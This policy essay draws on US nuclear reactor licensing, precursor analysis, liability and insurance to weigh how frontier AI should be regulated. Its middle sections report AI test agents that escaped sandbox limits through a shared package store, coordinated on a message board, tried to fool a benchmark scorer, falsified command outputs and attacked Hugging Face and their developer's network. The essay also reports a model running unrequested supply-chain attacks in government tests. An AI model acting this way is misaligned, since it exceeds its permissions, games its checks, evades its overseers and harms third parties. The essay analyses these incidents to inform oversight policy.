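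If an activity has a probability p of an accident in each trial, the probability of n trials without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or about e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so if p were larger than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate.

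A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. To show by experience alone that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The 95 or so reactors in the United States would take more than 300 years to reach that total.

If ten AI developers had worked for three years without a catastrophe, that would make 30 developer-years, and the upper bound would be about 10 percent a year for each developer. At that rate, at least one of the ten would cause a catastrophe in roughly two years out of three. Few people think the danger is that great, but the record alone isn't enough to tell a chance of one in ten from a chance of one in a million.

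Counting something more numerous doesn't help. A billion harmless chatbot conversations would put the upper bound at three catastrophes per billion conversations. If people held another billion the following year, the bound would still allow three catastrophes in that year.

The formula also assumes that every trial is alike. That is roughly true of a reactor from one year to the next, but AI developers release a new model every few months, often with abilities its predecessors lacked. A clean record with old models is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than 3/n implies. But tests, near misses and an understanding of how a system works are also evidence, and nuclear engineers have spent fifty years turning such evidence into estimates of accident risk.

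### How engineers estimate accidents that have not happened

The first reactor regulators relied on engineering judgment and on what the National Academies call deterministic analyses, in which engineers choose a set of severe accidents and work out whether the plant would withstand each one. These regulators did not estimate the odds of an accident. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, trace two ideas still in use to a 1973 government study, which did not try to calculate how often radiation might harm anyone. One is the design-basis accident, which a plant must survive without harming people or the environment. The other is defence in depth, the use of several safety systems so that no single failure leads to disaster.

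The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In a simple example with invented numbers, a plant loses its outside electricity once in 50 years. Its emergency diesel generators then fail to start 1 time in 1,000. When they do fail, the operators are too slow to restore power 1 time in 10, and the fuel overheats. Multiplying the three gives one accident of this kind in 500,000 reactor-years. Analysts repeat this for every sequence they can think of and add up the results. Generators, pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, so analysts can use those rates to estimate the chance of a large accident that has never happened.

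The method depends on a complete list of accident sequences, and its estimates are badly wrong if the failures share a cause. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the Reactor Safety Study relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979 but kept developing the technique.

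Such estimates allowed the NRC to say how safe it wanted reactors to be. Under its 1986 safety goals, a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. That comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. Because this risk is hard to calculate, the agency also uses a simpler benchmark, which is that a plant should suffer core damage, meaning that its fuel overheats and begins to break up, no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The goals guide the agency's decisions about rules, but licence holders do not each have to prove that they meet them.

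The NRC also studies accident precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. It set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and a review group had recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of operating experience (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Analysts read about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated a rate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one about every four years. For 1980 and 1981 the same method gave 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, or one accident in about sixty years for the same fleet. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protective features and weaker links between failures. He warns against reading a trend into the later reports,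 because the programme kept changing its methods.

In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power, shut down automatically and started its emergency generators, as designed. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) puts the chance that this event would have ended in core damage at 4 in a million. That was above the usual threshold of 1 in a million, so the event counted as a precursor. Power companies sent the NRC 165 event reports that year, from which analysts identified nine precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. A precursor is "significant" if the chance of core damage is at least 1 in 1,000. An earlier NRC report dated the most recent of those to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

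All this depends on a legal duty to report. Companies must tell the NRC about any failure of a safety function, and the penalties for failing to report are severe. The agency also keeps permanent inspectors at every plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

The accident record is too short to show whether the estimates are right. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and have had one accident that destroyed much of a core, at Three Mile Island. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, twice the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but with only one accident, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000. Worldwide, five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 4,000: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. However, no commercial reactor in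 the United States had a design like Chernobyl's, and the same tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima. The count also leaves out smaller accidents such as the one on Lake Erie.

The estimates have been more useful for showing the NRC which problems to focus on. By Hunter's figures, two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74 precursors of the past decade. He also points to a recent rise in emergency diesel generator failures. A regulator can act on findings like these even if the estimated overall accident rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

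### Scrutiny in proportion to the worst case

The NRC watches some reactors more closely than others. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors fell into the second of the agency's five performance categories for 2025, which means extra inspections. The agency also wants to vary what it requires before a reactor starts, and in May 2026 it proposed separate rules, called Part 57, for very small reactors. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (NRC, 2026) says the aim is to keep the requirements "commensurate with the potential hazards".

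To qualify, an applicant must show that a severe accident would give a person at the site boundary a radiation dose of no more than 1 rem. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural sources and medical scans. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which supports the proposal, explains that the limit applies to the whole duration of a "bounding" accident, one at least as bad as any the reactor could plausibly have. The reactor must also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

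According to National Law Review, the applicant can make its case in two ways. It can assume a deliberately extreme accident, which keeps the analysis simple, or it can leave out physically unrealistic events and analyse the worst credible one. In return it gets a lighter process, with no emergency planning zone around the plant and an operating licence that the NRC hopes to issue within 6 to 12 months of accepting the application. The NRC would still license each reactor, because it concluded that the Atomic Energy Act does not allow a blanket permission for building whole reactors. Part 57 was still a proposal in late October 2026, when the NRC finalised a different rule and called it the first major change since the president's 2025 order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

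The Breakthrough Institute argues that treating very different risks alike "is not more protective by default". The institute is an advocate, but the principle is hard to fault. It matters for AI because the 1 rem test is based on the size of the accident, not its likelihood, so a regulator can decide which activities deserve the closest scrutiny without knowing how likely an accident is.

The test works for reactors because a reactor can't release more radioactive material than it contains. Software has no such physical limit. The computing power used in training is a poor substitute, because reaching a given capability takes less of it every year. The closest counterpart is a test of the worst a model can do with its safeguards switched off.

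### What capability tests have found

Some of these tests give cause for concern. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, a model reached this level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI made the classification itself and has some commercial interest in advertising a powerful model, but it also restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities, which probably cost it sales.

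In a more independent check, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in simulated networks, with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the exercise. Real networks may be harder to attack because defenders respond, and the version customers get has the filters on. Even so, the results suggest that the newer model is better at attacking and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

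The evidence is weaker in biology. In 2025 researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus, either with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6 percent of the other group. That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Later models have far surpassed the mid-2025 models it used, and we can infer little from it about trained biologists. It does show that a model's knowledge of biology does not automatically make a beginner competent in the laboratory.

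Capability tests can also underestimate the danger. The 1 rem test avoids this bias by using a bounding accident, which is meant to be worse than anything that could really happen. A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and somebody with more time or better tools may get more. A regulator who used such tests to sort models would therefore need a generous safety margin. A dangerous capability also doesn't amount to a probability of disaster, since the harm usually depends on what people choose to do with the model.

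### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can happen when the safeguards around a capable model fail. It began inside OpenAI with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and reading the results. OpenAI trained and tested them in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of the agents could not reach the internet or one another, but the agents could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline.

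On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents did the same, and Artifactory became a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet by getting Artifactory to send a request to an outside address. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing.

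By 8 July the agents had a new board and were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce correct answers without breaking into anything. But some had read the published paper about the test, and messages on the board warned that the scorer might reject a flag obtained by cheating. The agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer and for genuine solutions elsewhere. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack that followed could not have improved their scores.

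On 9 July an agent broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day another agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. On 11 and 12 July agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They reached 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July and announced its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

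*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 percent. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified command outputs, but those the investigators saw were crude trials, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded some agents for similar cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

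An NRC analyst would treat the attack as a sequence of barriers. The sandboxes did not keep the agents off the internet or apart from one another. Monitoring worked in June, but the people who saw the alert let the test continue. Hugging Face's own defences then failed. Little prevented much worse damage except that the agents were after a test score. In a precursor analysis, the analyst would next estimate the chance that the event would have ended in catastrophe with all those barriers down, but nobody has the data for that. The attack resembles a precursor in form, but it can't yet be placed on the NRC's scale.

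OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. In October 2026, Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that, unless people are careful, such an incident will eventually cause large-scale harm, for instance by shutting down an electricity grid. The nuclear record suggests that such harm is not inevitable. American reactors had 74 precursors in ten years and no core damage, partly because companies had to report each one and the NRC could make them fix the cause.

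AI companies have no comparable routine. A reactor operator that lost control of a safety system would have to tell the NRC, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself on 27 June whether the alert mattered. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days on its premises, and the agreed scope excluded how well its safeguards had worked. According to The Decoder, METR, the research organisation that led the inquiry, has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months. There may be many incidents to investigate, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their models on real systems during testing.

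### Licensing without knowing the odds

Sceptics object that the nuclear comparison fails here. A reactor analyst can estimate the chance of an accident from known failure rates for pumps and generators, but AI has no comparable failure rates, so any figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, a regulator could not tell whether a model was safe enough and would end up refusing licences on intuition.

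The objection is partly correct. Probabilistic risk assessment would work badly for AI agents even if the failure rates existed. A generator does not try to defeat its safety system, but the agents in July searched for weaknesses, and whenever one found a flaw, it posted the method for hundreds of others to use. Multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers assumes that they fail for unrelated reasons, so it would have made the attack look almost impossible.

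Regulators can license a technology without knowing the odds of a catastrophe. Congress created reactor licences in 1954, but the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of severe accidents, did not appear until 1975. For two decades, regulators approved reactors by relying on engineering judgment, wide safety margins and analysis of hypothetical severe accidents. The lack of a calculated accident rate therefore does not rule out licensing AI models.

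Early reactor regulators did not know how often accidents would happen, but they understood quite well that in an accident the fuel would overheat, its containers would fail and radioactive material would escape. AI regulators would know less about how a disaster might unfold. The early reactor licences also protected the public less well than people assumed. The precursor study later estimated a rate of one core-damage accident in about 430 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, more than twenty times the benchmark that the NRC adopted afterwards. The reactors that had accidents at Lake Erie and Three Mile Island were both licensed. Regulators can license a technology without understanding its risks well, but the licences may give false comfort.

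Whether regulators who don't know the risk should require licences or only more measurement depends partly on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose a three-month review of a new model would cost society $5 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Thirty developer-years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of 10 percent, so a review might lower the risk by half a point, but they are also compatible with a risk so small that the review would be a waste. More measurement would narrow that range and cost less than holding back every model. It would also produce the near-miss reports that a future AI regulator would need, much as the NRC relied on its event reports.

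The events of 27 June exposed one clear weakness of measurement. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked, but the staff who saw its alert decided to continue. A duty to report would have given the same information to somebody with no stake in finishing the test, but that person would also have needed the authority to stop it. An emergency power to halt an activity would have been enough in that case, because the warning came two weeks before the attack. A licence adds something only when there may be no warning, or when the first warning would come too late to act on.

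The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest for a narrow class of models whose tests show a capability for very serious harm or are too weak to rule it out. For the rest, compulsory testing and incident reports would provide most of the protection at a lower cost. Like Part 57, this arrangement would sort by the worst case, but Part 57 requires a licence even for the safest reactors. A regulator would also have to say in advance what evidence would be enough for approval. If it demanded proof that a model's accident rate was below 1 in 10,000 a year, no developer could supply it from experience, and the licence would amount to a ban.

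## Harm that falls on the public

Reactor owners and AI developers do not automatically pay for the disasters they cause. If radiation reaches the next town, the people who fall ill had no say in building the plant and get none of its profits. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A company that ignores external costs will run risks it would refuse if it had to bear them all itself, including small risks of disaster.

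The law's usual remedy is to make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. *Liability for accidents* (2008), an encyclopedia article by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, explains why this can work. Suppose a company spends x dollars on care, the chance of an accident at that level of care is p(x), and an accident would cause harm worth h. Society does best when the total, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. Under strict liability the company pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault, so it faces that same total and chooses the best level of care without anyone telling it to.

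Under negligence, the more common rule, the company pays only if it took less care than a court requires. This rule also leads companies to take enough care if the court sets the right level. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does.

### When liability falls short

Safety regulation, the alternative to liability, imposes rules before anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell named four factors that determine which of the two works better: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

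Differences in knowledge usually favour liability over regulation, because liability leaves decisions to the people who understand the activity best. A reactor operator knows its own plant better than the NRC does. But the NRC collects event reports from every plant, so it may spot a common fault before most operators have encountered it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) allows for this by assuming that the company knows one part of the harm an accident would do and only the regulator knows the rest. A company that underestimates the part it doesn't know takes too little care, even if it would have to pay for all the harm.

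AI developers know far more about their models than any authority does, which is a reason to rely on liability. Governments know some things that developers don't, such as what terrorist groups are trying to make, and an institute that tests several companies' models can compare them. The developers' information advantage is probably still larger.

### A precaution the firm won't buy

A firm's ability to pay for the harm it causes matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve the chance and save society $500 million a year in expectation. But the firm can lose no more than its $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss only from $100 million to $50 million a year. The firm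 skips the precaution because it costs more than the firm would save.

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. The table shows how such a firm's decision changes with the amount it stands to lose.

| Most the firm can lose | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does it spend the $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $8 million | No |
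| $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion | $100 million | No |
| $600 billion | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |

These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule would work somewhat better if courts treated the precaution as required care, because a firm that took it would not be liable at all. The firm would then buy the precaution once it stood to lose more than $300 billion.

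A judgment-proof firm also chooses badly between precautions. A precaution that cut the harm from an accident from $1 trillion to $500 billion, without making it less likely, would save society as much on average as halving the chance of the accident, but it would save the firm nothing because either sum would bankrupt it.

Whether real developers are in this position depends on what we count as their assets. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams cites press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. If a catastrophe would destroy all of that value, the precaution would be worth $1 billion a year to the company's owners, and they would buy it. The owners can therefore have an incentive to be careful even if the company would have too little money left to compensate victims. Most of a company's market value is expected future profit, which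 would probably collapse before any case came to trial.

However, a catastrophe need not destroy the company that made it possible. If criminals used a stolen model to start an epidemic, the developer might go on selling the model. By contrast, a reactor accident bad enough to harm the neighbours nearly always ruins the reactor too, so the owner loses a plant worth billions whatever the courts decide. For harm of around $1 trillion, the largest developers may be less judgment-proof than the example suggests, while smaller ones are clearly judgment-proof. Nobody could pay for a much larger disaster. The article in Common Dreams points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm, but it cannot repair a harm that kills most of the people the company would owe.

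### Escaping the lawsuit

A radiation leak is easy to trace to a reactor, but a cancer that appears twenty years later looks like any other cancer. Tracing harm to an AI developer may be harder from the start. An attacker can combine several models, or run an open-weight one on a private machine where its developer cannot monitor it. Even a large American company's role may not be public at first. In July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents five days before OpenAI announced its part in it.

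Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If victims succeed in only one case out of four, courts should award four times the harm, so that the company's expected damages equal the harm it causes. This doesn't work against a firm that couldn't pay even the original amount. In the example above, if victims had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would save the firm just $25 million a year.

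With only a handful of frontier AI developers to supervise, the cost of a regulator's staff would be trivial next to the sums at stake, as it is for reactors. A regulator needs a budget every year, while courts do nothing until somebody is hurt, but lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Overall, the conditions favour regulation for both reactors and AI catastrophes, though developers' superior knowledge weakens the case for AI. They do not favour it for most everyday harm from AI. If a chatbot libels somebody, for example, the company can usually pay and the victim usually knows whom to sue.

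Shavell's model also shows that combining regulation with liability is often best. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it otherwise would, because liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. If companies are too poor or too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing to regulation. Frontier AI seems to fall into both cases, which suggests a narrow regulator for the largest dangers and ordinary lawsuits for the rest. The model assumes that the regulator knows how care reduces risk and how the harm varies between companies, which is a generous assumption for AI.

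Regulation in this sense could be a binding standard enforced by inspectors rather than a licence. A firm that could never pay for a catastrophe can still pay a $1 billion fine for skipping a $300 million precaution, so it would take the precaution if it expected to be caught. This depends on inspectors finding the breach before the harm occurs. If they were likely to find it only afterwards, the fine would come out of the same assets as the damages, and only a check in advance would help.

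A tax could also work without a licence. If the firm had to pay a tax equal to its expected harm, $1 billion a year, but only $500 million after taking the precaution, it would take the precaution. However, the tax authority would have to know that the chance of harm was 1 in 1,000. An insurance premium works like such a tax, except that a private company with its own money at stake estimates the chance.

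### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, requires reactor operators in the United States to insure against claims from the public and caps their liability. Reactor licences had existed for three years by then, but private companies remained reluctant to build because a single accident could bankrupt them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the required insurance and the liability cap as of July 2025.

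| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The licensees of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | The same licensees | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
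| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

A nuclear operator's liability is capped at a little over $16 billion, most of which its competitors would pay. The 95 participating reactors are the 94 in operation and one retired unit at San Onofre in California.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the primary cover. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the policy's $500 million limit. The pool describes that limit as a lifetime limit for the site, so earlier claims reduce what is left for later ones.

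A retrospective premium is an insurance charge that reactor operators pay only after an accident. It is the same for every power reactor of 100 megawatts or more (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An operator with one reactor would pay about a ninety-fifth of the second layer of insurance, whether it caused the accident or had run its own plant perfectly. The premium therefore gives each operator little extra reason to run its own plant safely, but a good reason to worry about safety at other plants. A post by the blogger aashishreddy suggests that this worry helped to create INPO, the industry's peer-review institute.

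Licensees pay the retrospective premium in annual instalments, and according to the American Nuclear Society the amounts rise with inflation every five years. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the 2004 maximum as $95.8 million per reactor and no more than $10 million in any one year, so collecting it all would have taken nearly ten years. The report examined reactors owned by limited liability companies. Such a company may own little except the reactor, and its parent doesn't normally answer for its debts, so its promise to pay later is worth less than a large utility's.

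The Act also channels liability to the operator. Victims do not have to work out whether the company running the plant, the builder or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame, because the operator's cover pays in each case. It also pays for accidents caused by theft or sabotage, and for accidents while fuel is on its way to the plant. Other property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so homeowners cannot buy their own cover.

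The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island tested the scheme. Insurers had $140 million available, and their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. More than 600 people and families also claimed lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had come to about $71 million, roughly half of the first layer, so the other operators never had to contribute. After the accident, the NRC worried about who would pay to clean up a ruined plant, and it now requires each site to carry $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleanup.

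The Act is stronger evidence that licences must come with insurance than that licences are necessary. Licensing came before the Act, but it didn't reassure investors or promise victims any money, and Three Mile Island was licensed when it had its accident. But the Act's cap on liability also makes licensing more important. If the firm in the example could lose at most $16 billion, halving its chance of catastrophe would be worth only $8 million a year to it, so someone else would have to require the precaution. In effect, Congress gave the public a guaranteed fund but gave up some of the pressure that unlimited liability would have put on operators. That would have been a bad trade if the NRC hadn't been inspecting the plants.

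### Carrying the scheme over to AI

The closest adaptation comes from Trout (2024), who proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that frontier developers be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, exclusive to the developer, and limited, and developers would have to insure against it. Trout would set the cap well above a company's assets, and he expects it to make little difference because those assets already limit what the company can pay. He doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

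The example suggests otherwise when good precautions are expensive. The firm still skips the $300 million precaution at $200 billion, but it wouldn't at $700 billion. Trout could answer that no insurer would cover $700 billion, or that the premium would stop development altogether, and he may well be right. In that case insurance cannot replace rules for the largest risks.

Trout's better argument is that insurers do more than pay claims. The developers that go furthest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill due this year. Insurers who share the whole risk would also inspect developers, model how accidents might happen, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. American Nuclear Insurers does much of this for reactors. Insurers in other industries often fail to, because a rival can copy their research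 or take customers who dislike being inspected. Trout thinks neither would happen if cover were compulsory and came from a single pool.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets a higher bar. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's inspections and conditions more than make up for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. Trout concludes that a specialised monopoly insurer for the few largest developers could do this for catastrophic risks, ideally as a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would forbid a developer to meet the insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer alone owns, because the developer would then be inspecting itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. He says he could not compare insurance with licensing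 in depth.

If a developer may not operate without insurance and only one insurer offers it, that insurer can stop the developer by refusing cover. The insurance requirement is then in effect a licence issued by a private company, without the hearings and appeals that a reactor applicant gets from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One point in Trout's favour is that the insurer loses money when it is wrong, unlike a government agency.

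In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw two other lessons from nuclear law. They argue that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems, because nuclear operators are liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They also suggest that a federal body should certify good safety practice, and that a liability cap could persuade companies to accept certification voluntarily. Nuclear history gives little support to this voluntary approach, because reactor operators had to accept the NRC's rules to run a reactor legally, and the liability cap was an additional benefit.

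Voluntary standards already carry some legal weight. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping it with a working radio, though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A developer that skips a cheap, well-known test could likewise lose in court even if its rivals skip it too, but the court could not collect more than the company has.

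Some proposals would draw compensation from other sources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, along with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If the harm would still bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry would pay the remaining cost.

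If five leading AI developers shared a fund the size of the nuclear industry's, which is spread across 95 reactors, each would owe about $3 billion, which they could afford. A $1 trillion fund would cost each developer $200 billion, and payment would fall due at the worst time, because an AI catastrophe would probably cut the value of every AI company at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably pay once claims exceed what the private sector can cover. The public would then bear the largest losses, and a government that covers an industry's losses has a strong claim to inspect it.

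### Pricing without a loss record

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. The blogger aashishreddy counts this among the obstacles to copying the nuclear scheme, because insurers could check their models of reactors against earlier incidents. It is also harder to prove that a model caused an epidemic, after several people have acted on its answers, than to prove that a reactor released radiation.

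*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional tests for whether a risk is insurable. Three of them are that losses happen by chance, that they are independent of one another so that many small premiums can pay for a few claims, and that the largest possible loss has a limit. Catastrophic AI risk does badly on all three, because some of the losses would be deliberate attacks, thousands of products depend on the same few models, and nobody can say how large the worst loss would be.

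Trout replies that insurers can estimate risk from its causes instead of from past claims, as nuclear insurers do, by modelling how an accident would unfold and sending engineers to inspect the plant. Nuclear insurers sold policies in 1957 even though they had no record of reactor accidents either, but they offered only $60 million of cover, and the government had to promise another $500 million. The precedent shows that insurers will cover a new and frightening risk up to a modest amount. Today's much larger fund took decades of reactor operation to build.

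Even a badly estimated premium can encourage precautions if it falls when a developer takes them. But an insurer guessing at the risk would have little basis for such discounts and might charge every developer the same high price, which would raise money for victims without making anybody more careful. Lawyers could also argue for years about which events counted as AI incidents. Compulsory insurance is worth having for the victims' sake, but it seems unlikely to replace the regulator soon.

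### Competition between developers

AI developers also impose costs on one another. Suppose a three-month safety delay is worth $300 million to each of two developers because it lowers the risk of a ruinous accident. The delay costs a developer $1 billion if it waits alone, because customers move to its rival, and $200 million if both wait. Neither will wait alone. Both would gain from waiting together, but each could gain more by promising to wait and then taking the other's customers. The public bears most of the resulting risk and has no part in the bargaining.

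Something similar seems to have happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause. The company had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The explanation is convenient for Anthropic, which earns more by continuing development, but it fits the incentives. In September, the company's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic far less than pausing alone.

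According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it in contracts it cannot cancel. A company that must pay for idle computers loses much more by pausing than one that can cancel its contracts. The article calls for a licence that would let the government order a pause regardless of such contracts.

Hatz describes a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals, as today's frontier developers would be, are especially dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can sometimes raise the total risk, because a developer that feels safer releases its system earlier.

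Reactor operators rarely lose customers to one another by spending an extra year on safety work, so competition can't explain why the United States licenses nuclear plants. Operators do share a reputation, and Three Mile Island hurt all of them. Trout expects a similar AI accident to hurt all AI companies. That gives the companies a reason to watch one another, but it may not outweigh their competition for customers.

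Competition is therefore a reason for licensing frontier AI that never applied to nuclear power. A licence binds every domestic developer at once, so none falls behind another by waiting. A binding standard would do the same if an authority could enforce it in time. The main weakness of the argument is that no American rule would bind a rival in China.

### Users, benefits and the victims of delay

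Much of the harm from AI comes from what users do, as when a fraudster uses a model to write messages or an employer carelessly trusts the wrong software. Making the developer pay for all of it would give users less reason to be careful, and many of them know more than the developer about how they are using the model. Nuclear law can channel liability to the operator without this problem because electricity customers cannot make a reactor melt down.

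The objection succeeds for ordinary harm, where the user can usually pay, but it is weaker for catastrophes. A lawsuit won't deter a terrorist, but the developer can at least refuse dangerous requests and guard the model against theft. Nuclear operators are already held responsible for sabotage for the same reason. The user's share of control also shrinks as systems act more on their own. For example, no user asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The argument for supervising the developer also fails for open-weight models after release, when the developer has no more control than anyone else, so any check on these models has to come before release.

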